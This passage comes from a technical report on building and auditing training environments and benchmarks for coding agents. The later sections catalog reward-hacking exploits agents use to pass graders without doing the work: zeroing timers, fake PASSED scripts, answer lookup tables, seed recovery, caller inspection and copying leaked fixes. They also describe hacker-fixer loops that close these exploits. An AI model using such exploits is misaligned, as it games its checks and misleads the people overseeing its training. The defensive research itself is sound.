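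- In 49 problems, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the `get_annotation` case.
- In 26, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. In one of these, a SymPy pull request had fixed three issues, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.
- The other seven had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them, and a faulty grader is one reason for such failures. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark.

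OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents ran the tests and studied the repositories, and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

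This estimate includes more than false rejects. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the most common problem the engineers named was that the tests miss part of the required work, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The 445 tasks that passed the filter didn't get the deeper review, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

OpenAI carried out both audits alone, apart from the engineers it recruited. It also sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it benefits if a model's failures turn out to come from flaws in the benchmark. Dan and colleagues provide a check from outside the company, but they have their own interests, since they work at Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, and at Reflection, which trains models.

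Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, or 66% in total. This is far more than 30%, but 228 of the repairs dealt only with facts about the environment or the grading setup, such as running fewer unrelated tests. In 141 tasks the tests required something that the instruction didn't state, and in another 15 they contradicted the instruction. Together these make up 21% of the benchmark, which is the figure closest to OpenAI's. In one of these tasks, the instruction led two models to report an application's name as "Sample.app", while the test required "Sample". The two teams sorted the faults differently, so their figures don't have to match, but both found a mismatch between instruction and tests in a large share of the tasks.

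After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so at most four can still be impossible to pass. The high score doesn't show that the tests reject wrong patches, and Rajan later got wrong patches to pass them in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

### Wrong answers made from right ones

Grader mutation is another way to look for false accepts. The builder damages a correct output in a known way and checks whether the grader still accepts it. Rajan tried this on 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark that asks for scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. A program created 780 damaged outputs by rescaling numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows, cutting off part of the data, or replacing values with a constant or with NaN ("not a number"). It then ran each output through the task's real grader.

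Of the 40 graders, 35 accepted nothing that was clearly wrong, given their stated precision. Four accepted outputs with larger distortions than that precision allows. The remaining grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave the full reward even when the location of every optimum was NaN. Rajan produced working fixes for four of the five faulty graders. The unrepaired one accepts a susceptibility map even when all its values are 34% too high. The standard method for making such maps tends to underestimate the values, and an expert has to decide how much error is acceptable.

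Rajan's attacks had missed all five faults. Single attempts by a language model got past none of these graders, and an agent with up to an hour per task failed on the four tasks it finished. An attacker looks for a way to avoid the work, and a loose tolerance doesn't provide one, because an agent must do nearly all the work of making a correct map to produce one that is 34% too high. Mutation starts with the correct map and measures directly how far the values can drift before the grader rejects them. It also reveals columns that the grader never reads.

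An agent can run into these faults without trying to cheat. If it makes a scaling error and still gets the full reward, training reinforces the error.

Mutation takes little compute because it needs no language model, and it works for code as well. A builder could change the factor 60 in the reference solution for `parse_duration`, or delete the check for unknown units, and confirm that a test fails each time. The method covers only the kinds of damage the builder thinks of, and it cannot reveal that the reference output itself is wrong. Harmless changes can test for false rejects in the same way. For example, if row order doesn't matter, the grader should still accept a correct table after a program shuffles its rows.

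## What do trial runs show before training starts?

Trial runs put an actual attempt through a task to check that its instruction, sandbox and grader work together. A builder can miss a mismatch between them even after reading the task closely. It makes sense to start with the trials that need no language model, so that fewer tasks reach the more expensive trials that do.

### Trials without a model

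The simplest trial is to run the grader before and after applying the reference solution. For `parse_duration`, the test that expects 90 must fail the first time and pass the second. If it passes both times, it doesn't test for the bug. If it fails both times, the sandbox may lack a package or the reference solution may be incomplete.

Few tasks get through this step. In *SWE-rebench V2*, only 41,349 of 583,809 candidate pull requests produced a working installation with at least one fail-to-pass test. For SWE-Universe, Chen and colleagues let the agent that builds each environment run this trial and revise its script after a failure. On a separate set of pull requests, the revisions raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%. The trial can also fail because of the grader's own code. Du and colleagues found that the reference patch was applied incorrectly in about 2.5% of the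 tasks they inspected.

In the next trial, the agent does nothing and must score 0. For a bug fix, this mostly repeats the first half of the previous trial, but in other tasks the starting state may already satisfy the grader. Suppose an agent has to cancel one order, and the grader checks only that all other orders are unchanged. An idle agent gets the full reward, while one that attempts the task may make a mistake and get nothing, so training would favour idleness. The trial also flags tasks in which the agent should change nothing, such as those where it should refuse a forbidden refund. For these, the grader must also check the agent's reply.

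The reference solution must also score 1 every time. For each terminal task, Reflection runs a script with the reference solution five times and a do-nothing script five times, and requires scores of 1.0 and 0.0 throughout. Repetition can expose flaky tests, but five runs catch only the worst cases. With the earlier flaky grader, which rejects 18% of correct solutions, the reference solution would still pass five times in a row with probability

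0.818^5 ≈ 0.37

so more than a third of such graders would get through. With the three runs that *SWE-rebench V2* uses, 55% would. (Its three runs removed 970 of 33,049 tasks.) If a grader rejects correct work only 5% of the time, a builder needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen.

*Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a check that replays a recorded sequence of actions with the tools and grader used in training, and requires the replay to score at least 0.99. Unlike a script that only puts the correct files in place, the replay also tests the tools.

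The last trial without a model sends the reference solution through the same submission path as a rollout. Reflection extracts the solution as a patch, applies it in the separate grading sandbox and runs the grader under the training limits. Suppose the fix for `parse_duration` adds a file, `units.py`. The tests pass in the builder's sandbox, but a plain `git diff` leaves out files that Git isn't tracking yet, so the patch lacks `units.py` and the tests fail in grading. Every agent that adds a file would lose its reward for the same reason. A test suite that needs 10 GB of memory may also pass on the builder's machine but crash in a training sandbox limited to 8 GB.

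### Attempts by models and people

A task can pass all these trials and still be impossible for an agent. Reflection points out that a reference script may not follow the paths an agent would take, and can hide problems in the environment. For example, a script that writes a known answer into a file will work even if the agent has no tool for finding that answer.

The next step is therefore to attempt each task afresh. In the pipeline of *ProgAgent* (2026), which trains models to use tools through programs, an independent agent writes and runs its own solver for each task. The agent then checks whether the tools, the starting state and the grader agree with the instruction. The team repairs faulty tasks and checks them again.

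Larger batches of rollouts by a reference model show how often it succeeds, and their logs help explain why. Reflection has a judge read the successful rollouts for signs of cheating and for problems such as missing tools. It also runs agents told to cheat. In its early batches of generated tasks, Reflection found sandboxes that were too small, graders that ran out of time, ambiguous descriptions and tasks that were too easy. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a paper on training agents for many kinds of application, describes using such logs to discard tasks with failed calls to outside services, abnormal endings or too many rollouts cut off at the length limit.

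The most expensive trial is an attempt by a person who hasn't seen the solution. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a 0% pass rate may be infeasible unless a second annotator has solved it blind. For Foody's ten-hour example task, this would cost another $1,500, so it makes sense mainly for valuable tasks that no model has solved. One accepted solution proves that the task is possible, but a failure doesn't prove it impossible, because the annotator may have lacked the time or the skill.

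### How many rollouts it takes to measure difficulty

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts (1.6% or 0.8%). One person suggested a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model may learn to solve the hardest ones later in training. The builder might retire a task once it reaches a pass rate of about 70%.

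These are rules of thumb, but simple probability shows what they require. If the true pass rate is p and the rollouts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A task with a true pass rate of 2% therefore has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts and a 92% chance in 128. During training, a group of rollouts also needs at least one failure, since equal rewards teach the model nothing. The chance that a group of 16 has mixed results is

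1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

| True pass rate | At least one success in 64 | At least one success in 128 | Mixed results in a group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 72% | 15% |
| 2% | 73% | 92% | 28% |
| 5% | 96% | 99.9% | 56% |
| 30% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99.7% |
| 70% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 99.7% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 56% |

A task that the model solves 2% of the time suits a laboratory that trains with groups of 64 attempts. With groups of 16, the model would learn nothing from 72% of the groups, because every attempt would fail. Tasks with a 70% success rate are probably retired because the model has already learned most of what it can from them, and harder tasks make better use of the same computing. A success at 70% gets an advantage of only about +0.65, compared with +1.53 at 30%. Avoiding useless groups can't be the reason for retiring them, because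 tasks at 70% give mixed results as often as tasks at 30%.

Many pipelines estimate difficulty from far fewer than 64 rollouts, so some of their estimates are inaccurate. *Rollout-Time Intervention* reports that its starting model failed all three rollouts on 17 of 20 hard tasks, and concludes that ordinary reinforcement learning would get no reward on those 17. But a model that solves a task 20% of the time will fail three rollouts in a row 51% of the time, so some of the 17 may be learnable without help.

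Screening tasks with fewer rollouts than each training group uses can also remove useful tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes a screen with 16 rollouts per software task. It removed the tasks that the model solved every time and a random 90% of those it never solved. Training then used 64 rollouts per task. A task that the model solves 2% of the time has a 72% chance of no successes in 16 rollouts, so this screen would remove it with a probability of 65%. In training, the same task would have produced both successes and failures in 73% of its groups.

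*ProgAgent* keeps a task only if the reference model's pass rate over eight rollouts is above 0 and below 80% at each of four task sizes. A task with a true pass rate of 20% at every size would have at least one success at all four sizes only 48% of the time. The screen still kept 215 of 250 tasks, which suggests that most were of medium difficulty for the model.

Builders can save rollouts by stopping at a task's first success. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) notes that one success is enough to show that the pass rate is above zero. With a limit of 16 rollouts, a task with a 30% pass rate needs 3.3 rollouts on average. An impossible task still needs all 16, and a builder who also wants to remove easy tasks has to continue after the first success.

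### Tasks that no rollout solves

If every rollout fails, the task may be too hard, underspecified, broken or wrongly graded, since all of these produce a score of 0. More rollouts help separate hard tasks from impossible ones, but slowly. Suppose 20% of the tasks in a collection are impossible to pass and the rest have a true pass rate of 2%. Among the tasks without a success, the impossible ones make up 26% after 16 rollouts per task, 48% after 64 and 77% after 128. Even after 128 rollouts, a builder who discards all the unsolved tasks loses some sound ones, and these hard tasks are the most useful for training a model as it improves.

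*SWE-rebench V2* has data showing this trade-off. Its team ran seven models on 300 tasks, three times each, and used the failures to develop labels for suspected faults, such as tests that expect an unstated name or instructions that depend on an outside web page. It then compared clean and flagged tasks of similar size and language. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the clean tasks at least once, but only 4% of the flagged ones.

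Keeping only the tasks that Gemini solved would remove 96% of the flagged tasks, but also 66% of the clean ones. In a collection with equal numbers of both, the clean share would rise from 50% to about 89%. The samples were small, and the comparison may exaggerate how well the filter separates the two groups because the labels came from studying these models' failures.

Reading the failed attempts costs less than discarding so many good tasks. For science questions, Reflection has a model solve each one several times and then examines the question, the reference answer and the graded attempts together:

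- If several attempts agree with each other but not with the reference answer, the reference is probably wrong.
- If a rejected answer is reasonable under another reading, the question is ambiguous.
- If equivalent answers get different grades, the judge is unreliable.
- If none of these applies, the question may simply be hard.

Reflection also uses judges to diagnose unsolved coding tasks during training. For terminal tasks, it uses a simpler method and discards any that a strong model can't solve within a fixed number of attempts, though it acknowledges that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is faulty.

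Other teams keep some unsolved tasks. *AgentOmnia* describes a training set of 5,000 tasks spread evenly over pass rates from 0% to 80%. Each task has a recorded correct solution, which is some evidence that the unsolved ones are possible. Yang, Liu and colleagues keep a random 10% of their unsolved tasks, which limits wasted computing but keeps broken tasks at the same rate as hard ones. It would be better to keep the same number of unsolved tasks but choose ones that a person or a stronger model has solved.

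Unsolved tasks waste computing, and they can also harm training if the grader gives partial scores. Failed rollouts then get different rewards, and the model learns from differences between wrong answers. Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA found that such tasks made training less stable in a separate code-repair stage, in which a model scored the patches, so they ignored any task on which no rollout scored above 0.5.

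### How the reference model shapes the collection

A task's pass rate depends on the model attempting it, so the choice of reference model affects which tasks a builder keeps. In the *SWE-rebench V2* trials, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32.7% of the 300 tasks at least once in three attempts, while the open model gpt-oss-120b solved 14.3%. A builder who required at least one success would keep 98 tasks with the first model and 43 with the second.

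Filtering also changes the mix of subjects. The trials included 60 tasks in each of five programming languages. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 23.3% of its attempts in Python and 5.6% in Scala, a ratio of about four to one. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 36.1% and 19.4%, a ratio of less than two to one. Filtering with DeepSeek would therefore remove a larger share of the Scala tasks, even though a model that is weak in Scala needs practice in it.

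The best way to judge how hard tasks currently are is to try them with the model that will be trained, in the same harness. Chen and colleagues use their base model to remove tasks that are too hard or too easy, though they don't report the cutoffs or how many tasks they removed. But this filtering discards tasks the model can't yet begin to solve, which leaves gaps in the collection where the model is weakest.

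If a stronger reference model solves a task, the task is possible, but the model being trained may still never succeed on it. A task that is easy for a strong model may also still be useful for a weaker one. Yang, Liu and colleagues removed competition programming problems that gpt-oss-120b solved in all eight attempts, which left only 3,500 problems for a model with about a quarter as many parameters.

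Changing the harness can have a similar effect. Du and colleagues screened tasks with the model Qwen3.6-27B in the OpenHands harness. When they trained in the OpenCode harness instead, about 43% of the eight-rollout groups still had no variation in reward. The small group size may explain much of this, but a model may also solve different tasks when it has different tools.

Using several reference models reduces dependence on any one of them, and differences in their results help identify which tasks to keep. For web-search questions, Reflection keeps a task if a strong model's pass rate is at least 12.5 percentage points higher than a weak model's, or if the weak model never succeeds. When the weak model does better, the reference answer is often plausible but wrong. The second condition admits questions that neither model can answer, so other checks have to find the broken ones among them.

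The measurements also become outdated as the model learns. At the start of Beam's training, the model reliably solved about 10% of Reflection's competition programming problems, and by the end about 70%. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* therefore remeasures the remaining tasks with intermediate versions of the model.

### What filtering leaves and what it costs

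Published yields are hard to compare because they start at different points. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts from all merged pull requests in 5,200 repositories. Its pipeline, Scale-SWE, builds environments for at most ten pull requests per project, tests each of the others in the environment of the nearest of these, and discards those that fail. *Let It Flow* (2025), on an agent model called ROME, starts with 60,000 candidates that the team already considered high-quality and uses several models to select the moderately difficult ones. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) starts from an existing collection of tasks, which GPT-5.4 judges against a rubric before a capable agent attempts them.

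| Pipeline | Start | Result | Share kept | Main filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 6 million pull requests | 100,000 | 1.7% | Selection of pull requests, installation, tests |
| *SWE-rebench V2* | 583,809 candidates | 32,079 | 5.5% | Installation, tests before and after the fix, clarity, three repeated runs |
| Chen and colleagues | About 1 million candidates | 717,122 | About 72% | Installation, script before and after the fix, check for fake tests |
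| Du and colleagues | 36,884 candidates | 21,681 | 59% | Static checks, installation, grader validation |
| *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* | 14,399 environments | About 3,500 | 24% | Quality rubric, solution by a reference agent |
| *Let It Flow* | About 60,000 candidates | About 2,000 | 3% | Pass rates of several models, stability, agreement between instruction and tests |
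| *ProgAgent* | 250 tasks | 215 | 86% | Pass rates of one model |

Part of the gap between *SWE-rebench V2* and SWE-Universe comes from how they handle installation. *SWE-rebench V2* makes one installation attempt per repository and reuses the result for all of that repository's tasks. Installation succeeds for only about 20% of repositories, and all tasks from the rest are lost. SWE-Universe handles each pull request separately and allows up to 100 turns.

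The installation agent in *SWE-rebench V2* used about $1,900 of model calls on 21,692 repositories, or 9 cents each. Building and checking the candidates took 26,400 hours of machine time, about 49 minutes for every task kept. These figures don't include rollouts to measure difficulty, which would probably cost much more. At $1.50 per rollout, the price implied by Erdil and colleagues' assumptions for 2025, 16 rollouts on each of the 32,079 tasks kept would cost about $770,000. Rollouts with a small open model would cost far less.

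Whether such a screen saves computing depends on how many useless tasks it finds and how often the builder would have trained on them. Screening a task with 16 rollouts takes a quarter as much computing as one training group of 64. The screen therefore saves computing if more than 25% of the tasks are useless and the builder uses each task once, or if more than 5% are useless and the builder uses each task in five training runs. This assumes that the screen removes only useless tasks, which a small number of rollouts can't guarantee.

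Successful trial rollouts can also be reused as examples for a model to imitate. Zhao and colleagues collected 71,498 good rollouts on 25,000 of their tasks. Training on them raised a small model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22% to at least 60% (the paper gives both 60% and 64%). Chen and colleagues collected 500,000 successful rollouts in SWE-Universe. Training on these raised another model's score from 50.3% to over 61%, before any reinforcement learning.

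## How are exploits found and closed?

Trial runs show whether a task works for an agent that tries to solve it. Reinforcement learning also rewards an agent that finds a way to pass without solving the task, so the builder has to look for such exploits, close them, and check after each fix that correct solutions still pass.

### The parts that permit exploits

It helps to sort exploits by the part of the environment that permits them, because each part needs a different repair.

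Weak tests leave some of the instruction unchecked. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to change a script written for the bash shell so that it runs in dash, a simpler shell. One agent only added a line that restarts the script in bash. The tests checked only the output and the exit code, so the agent passed. The fix is to test the missing requirement, for instance by running the script on a machine without bash.

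If the grading files are editable, the agent can change what the grader relies on. KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for fast programs for graphics processors, measures their speed with Python's `time.perf_counter`. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that the submitted code can replace this function with one that always returns zero, so the grader calculates an infinite speed-up. Dan and colleagues wrote an attack that edits no source code. It replaces the program `python3` with a script that prints "PASSED", and it got full marks when the grader ran in the agent's sandbox. Grading in a fresh sandbox stops this attack, and it also caught agents that had forged a software package they couldn't download. A forged package inside the submitted patch would still get through, so Dan and colleagues search the patches for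 imitations.

Answers can leak through the Git history and the network, so builders delete the history and cut off network access. Dan and colleagues found that a model had copied published fixes from GitHub in 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them. Answers can also leak through the task itself. In a cipher task that Rajan attacked, the hidden text came from sentences the agent could read.

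Predictable test data lets an agent prepare its answers in advance. One scientific task requires a program that recovers text stored in DNA sequences. Its grader generated the text from a fixed random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" values. Rajan's attacker wrote a decoder that used the same seed to regenerate the text.

### A table of answers for `parse_duration`

The hidden tests for `parse_duration` use six strings. Four are valid durations, and "5x" and "1h5x" must raise a `ValueError`. This code passes all of them:

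```python
ANSWERS = {"1h30m": 90, "2h5m": 125, "2h": 120, "45m": 45}

def parse_duration(text):
    if text in ANSWERS:
        return ANSWERS[text]
    raise ValueError(text)
```

The instruction gives the agent two of the valid strings, and the agent would have to guess the others or find them in a leaked test file. Real agents do write lookup tables of test cases. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, for example, Rajan's attacker replaced a program that rewrites search queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

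Adding a seventh string to the tests would only make the table longer. A better repair is to generate durations at grading time:

```python
rng = random.SystemRandom()
for _ in range(20):
    h, m = rng.randint(1, 99), rng.randint(1, 59)
    assert parse_duration(text=f"{h}h{m}m") == 60 * h + m
```

The grader picks the numbers first and builds the string from them, so it has the answer without parsing anything. There are 99 × 59 = 5,841 possible strings. Even a lookup table containing 90% of them would pass all 20 checks only 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). The hours always come first because the instruction doesn't specify whether "30m1h" is valid. The six old tests stay because the new ones don't cover single units or errors.

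The builder now has to attack the repaired grader. Suppose someone replaces `SystemRandom()` with `Random(7)` to make the results reproducible. An agent that learns the seed can generate the 20 strings itself and put them in a table. The builder should choose a new seed after the agent stops, and record it so others can repeat the result. All rollouts in a group should get the same seed, or a faulty solution may score higher than an identical one because it drew easier strings.

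A second attack works with any seed. Python lets a function inspect the code that called it, so `parse_duration` could read `h` and `m` from the test and return `60 * h + m` without looking at the text. To prevent this, the grader can run the submitted function in a separate process that receives only the text, and compare the result outside that process. Rajan found a similar exploit, a patch for the astronomy library Astropy that checked which function had called it and behaved differently inside the two tests.

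### Attack, repair and re-attack

Many tasks have several exploits at once. In one task from SETA, a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, the agent has to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions. Zhong and colleagues report three ways to fake it:

- install empty packages with the right names;
- start a dummy process that looks like the display server;
- replace the program that lists the resolutions with a script that prints the three expected values.

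A check that this program is genuine would block only the last of these.

Xiaomi therefore reruns its hack agent, an adversarial agent that looks for leaks in the company's coding tasks, after every repair. The company gives it examples from earlier experiments, such as answers recovered from a cache, and also asks it to look for new exploits. The agent found many that Xiaomi had not seen in training, and it kept finding more in later rounds. Xiaomi stopped when the agent could no longer exploit any of the environments, but doesn't report how many rounds this took. A stronger agent might have continued to find exploits.

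Zhong and colleagues measured how common exploits are in 1,968 terminal tasks from five collections. They told three models to pass each task without solving it and didn't show them the grader. The models earned the reward in 4,848 rollouts, and a model judge classified 75% of these as hacks. The hacks covered 323 tasks, or 16% of the total. People checked the first 49 of these tasks and found no mistakes by the judge.

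Zeng and colleagues, whose team includes several of the same people, later gave different figures for what seems to be the same audit. They count 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%, but report the same number of hacks as the earlier paper. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, they count 47 hackable tasks out of 89, up from 13 in the earlier paper. The SETA count is 238 in both papers, so the whole difference comes from the Terminal-Bench collections, which overlap, and the teams may have treated duplicates differently. Until someone explains the gap, 16% to 22% is a fair summary of the share of tasks that are hackable.

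To close the exploits, Zhong and colleagues run a loop with three agents:

1. A hacker tries up to three times to earn the full reward without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer studies the attack and edits the grader to block it.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If the new grader accepts its work, the edit stays. If not, the system undoes the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.
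4. The hacker attacks the new version. The loop ends when three attacks in a row fail or after ten rounds.

The solver is necessary because a grader that rejects everything has no exploits. To save compute on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues ran the reference solution instead of a solver. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of compiling code, and the check didn't detect the problem because the reference solution doesn't compile code that way.

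The hacker can read the grader, although an agent in training cannot. This helps a weak model find attacks that a stronger one might discover later. KernelBench calculates speed-up by dividing a reference program's running time by the submission's. One hacker saw that it could slow down the reference program, and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without access to the grader, no hacker found this attack.

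Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then attacked the result with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pro's success rate on KernelBench fell from 76% to 0%. All the KernelBench tasks share one grader, so a repair for one task protects the others. Terminal-Bench tasks have different graders, and there the rate fell only from 39% to 17% across 77 tasks. When the attacker received descriptions of published exploits, the rate fell from 50% to 39%.

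### Hardening with a weaker model

Zeng and colleagues extended the loop and tested it against newer models. They first run the reference solution and use the files it changes to decide which of the agent's files to copy into a separate grading sandbox. The fixer can edit the grader and can also shorten the list of files to copy later. A repair must pass three checks: a review of the edit, a replay of known correct solutions, and a new solution by an agent that hasn't seen the grader or the reference solution.

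Testing a repair with a new solution catches faults that replaying recorded solutions misses. In one task, a repair accepted all 11 recorded solutions but failed to copy a file that a new, correct solution needed. The system rejected the repair, and the fixer added the file to the list of files to copy.

GPT-5.6-Luna, the weaker model, did the hardening. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 then earned the reward on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, as a percentage of attempts:

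| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts | Attacks without seeing the grader | Attacks after reading the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Separate grading sandbox | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 92.8 | 18.3 | 76.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8 | 13.1 | 72.9 |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |
| 15 rounds without the three checks | 71.2 | 7.5 | 57.5 |
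| One repair, after collecting up to 15 successful attacks | 93.8 | 24.5 | 83.3 |

The separate sandbox accounts for most of the fall from 69.9% to 12.1%. Without the three checks, the grader blocks more attacks but also rejects much more honest work, which would be a poor trade-off for training. Repeated repair also works better than a single repair based on many attacks. In an Astropy task, for example, the hacker disabled the comparison function that the tests used. The fixer wrote a new one, and the hacker overwrote that too. The single repair still relied on the original function, because nobody had attacked the repaired version.

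An agent in training can't read the grader, but over thousands of rollouts it can learn from the reward which attempts worked. If it tries to cheat, its chance of success may therefore be somewhere between 12.1% and 63.1%. These figures come from attackers that were instructed to cheat, so they measure how exploitable the tasks are, not how often an ordinary agent would exploit them.

Luna could solve all 102 tasks, so the results provide little evidence about the harder tasks that a stronger model needs. On SETA, whose generated tasks more closely resemble training material, Opus 5's success rate without seeing the grader fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on training to future work.

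### Running the repair on both solutions

An attacker's patch that passes the tests may simply be correct. Rajan tested for this in an audit of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A model received the bug report, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labelled as the fix to avoid. It proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

Rajan first compared the text of the passing patches with the reference solution and removed the copies. For the rest, another model wrote a short program that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs. A patch counted as an exploit only if its result differed from the reference solution's on at least one input.

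| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks where the results differ on an input in the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 22.4% (11 tasks) | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 32 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference solution, average of three runs | 24 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The stronger attacker found exploits in more than twice as many tasks, so a "hackability rate" means little without the attacker's name. The 32.0% is closer to training conditions, where the agent doesn't see the reference solution. In that experiment, 28 of the 91 passing patches were the reference fix, and the attacker had labeled one of them the "minimal true fix". Counting every passing patch as an exploit would have treated these correct fixes as evidence of faulty tests.

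Rajan also checked whether models pass the hackable tasks more often. Across 134 public sets of results, models' pass rate on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 exploited in its first run was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of this gap arises because these tasks are easier to pass, honestly or not. A small effect of weak tests remains when the three attack runs are combined.

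The repairs were less reliable than the attacks. A model wrote new tests to block the exploits, and Rajan ran each one on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed, for reasons such as a wrong import or a check that required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Adding the failing tests to the grader would have made it reject correct solutions.

A model judge also assessed whether the tests blocked the exploits they targeted. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the code, and 31 were right. Of the other 30 tests, 14 failed on the reference solution and 16 passed on both the reference solution and the exploit. In one version of the experiment, the judge classified 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one.

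The builder therefore has to check every repair against both the reference solution, which must pass, and the exploit, which must fail. In the `parse_duration` task, a new test that expects 90 for "1.5h" would stop the table of answers, but it would also reject the reference solution, which accepts only whole numbers. A new test for "2h5m" would accept the reference solution but also the table, which already contains that string. Tests that use the generated durations accept the reference solution and reject the table.

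The runs can also go wrong without reporting an error. One of Rajan's scripts applied the parts of a patch that fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. The check should stop if a patch does not apply completely. Another part of the pipeline read from a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of 20 repairs targeted the wrong exploit.

The audit covered only 49 tasks, from two of the benchmark's 12 projects. It found 11 exploits, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be from about 13% to 36%. The repair experiment had only eight hackable tasks. Claude models carried out the attacks, wrote the tests and did the judging, so they may share blind spots. A person read only the 20 patches from the first attacker that remained after the text comparison, and none of the 179 that differed in the runs with Sonnet 5.5. Some of these patches may be valid alternative fixes. The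 figures for inputs in the bug report are more reliable but much lower.

The method works on a larger scale. Rajan later confirmed 324 wrong fixes among the rewarded SWE-smith rollouts, again using only models as judges. For 290 of them, the pipeline produced a test that the reference solution passes and the wrong fix fails.

### Repair projects

Dan and colleagues repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. They report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that the last round of audits had flagged, or about two hours per flagged task. Spreading those hours over all 480 tasks would give a misleading average of about 50 minutes each. Engineers also revised 387 tasks flagged in an earlier round, and many of the other changes were routine edits to grading files.

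Even so, Rajan found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks from the repaired collection. The attacker had one attempt per task with the tests hidden and one with them visible. Another 35 tasks had passing patches that Rajan could not classify. In one of those 23 tasks with exploits, the agent had to add a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, and the exploit rejected only the two arguments in the tests.

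The project's rules help explain this result. Apart from one added check, the engineers wrote no new tests, so they discarded 33 tasks whose tests they had found too weak. One of the two audits looked for behaviour that no test covered, but its agent only read the files, whereas Rajan's attacker wrote patches and ran them. All 23 tasks now have an additional test that rejects the exploit and accepts the reference solution.

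Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe a similar project for Terminal-Bench 2.0. One agent collects problem reports and records of past attempts, a second looks for faults and proposes repairs, and a third challenges the proposals and reruns the reference solution. The benchmark's maintainers make the final decision. They repaired 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. A task could have more than one fault:

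- In 57% of the repaired tasks, the instruction and the tests disagreed. One grader required a database file to stay identical to the last byte, which the instruction had not mentioned.
- In 43%, something outside the task had changed, such as a package or a website.
- In 29%, the sandbox had too little time, memory or disk space. The repaired tasks give the reference solution at least 1.5 times what it needs.

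The agents help with triage but can't replace the maintainers. They flagged 71.4% of the 28 tasks that were eventually repaired, and 57.1% of their flags were for tasks in that set. These percentages imply 35 flagged tasks, 20 of which were repaired. The agents also helped choose the repairs, so an independent test might give lower figures. The repairs raised some agents' scores by more than 10 percentage points, but the ranking of the 19 agents stayed nearly the same.

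Both projects mainly fixed cases where graders had rejected correct solutions. People notice these faults because their good work fails, but few complain about a pass they didn't earn. Rajan found four wrong solutions that had passed in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and version 2.1 fixed none of the faults that let them pass.

### Repair before training or during it

Researchers disagree about when to close exploits. Zhong, Zeng and their colleagues do it before training, so the model never earns a reward for the exploits they find. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, argue that some exploits appear only once training has made the model more capable, so repair has to continue during training.

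A team at Tencent tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They built 256 training repositories, 32 for each of eight types of weakness, such as editable tests or a readable file of expected answers. They first trained the model on 11,000 example solutions, 3,000 of which involved cheating. Then they ran reinforcement learning for 160 steps, with 256 rollouts per step.

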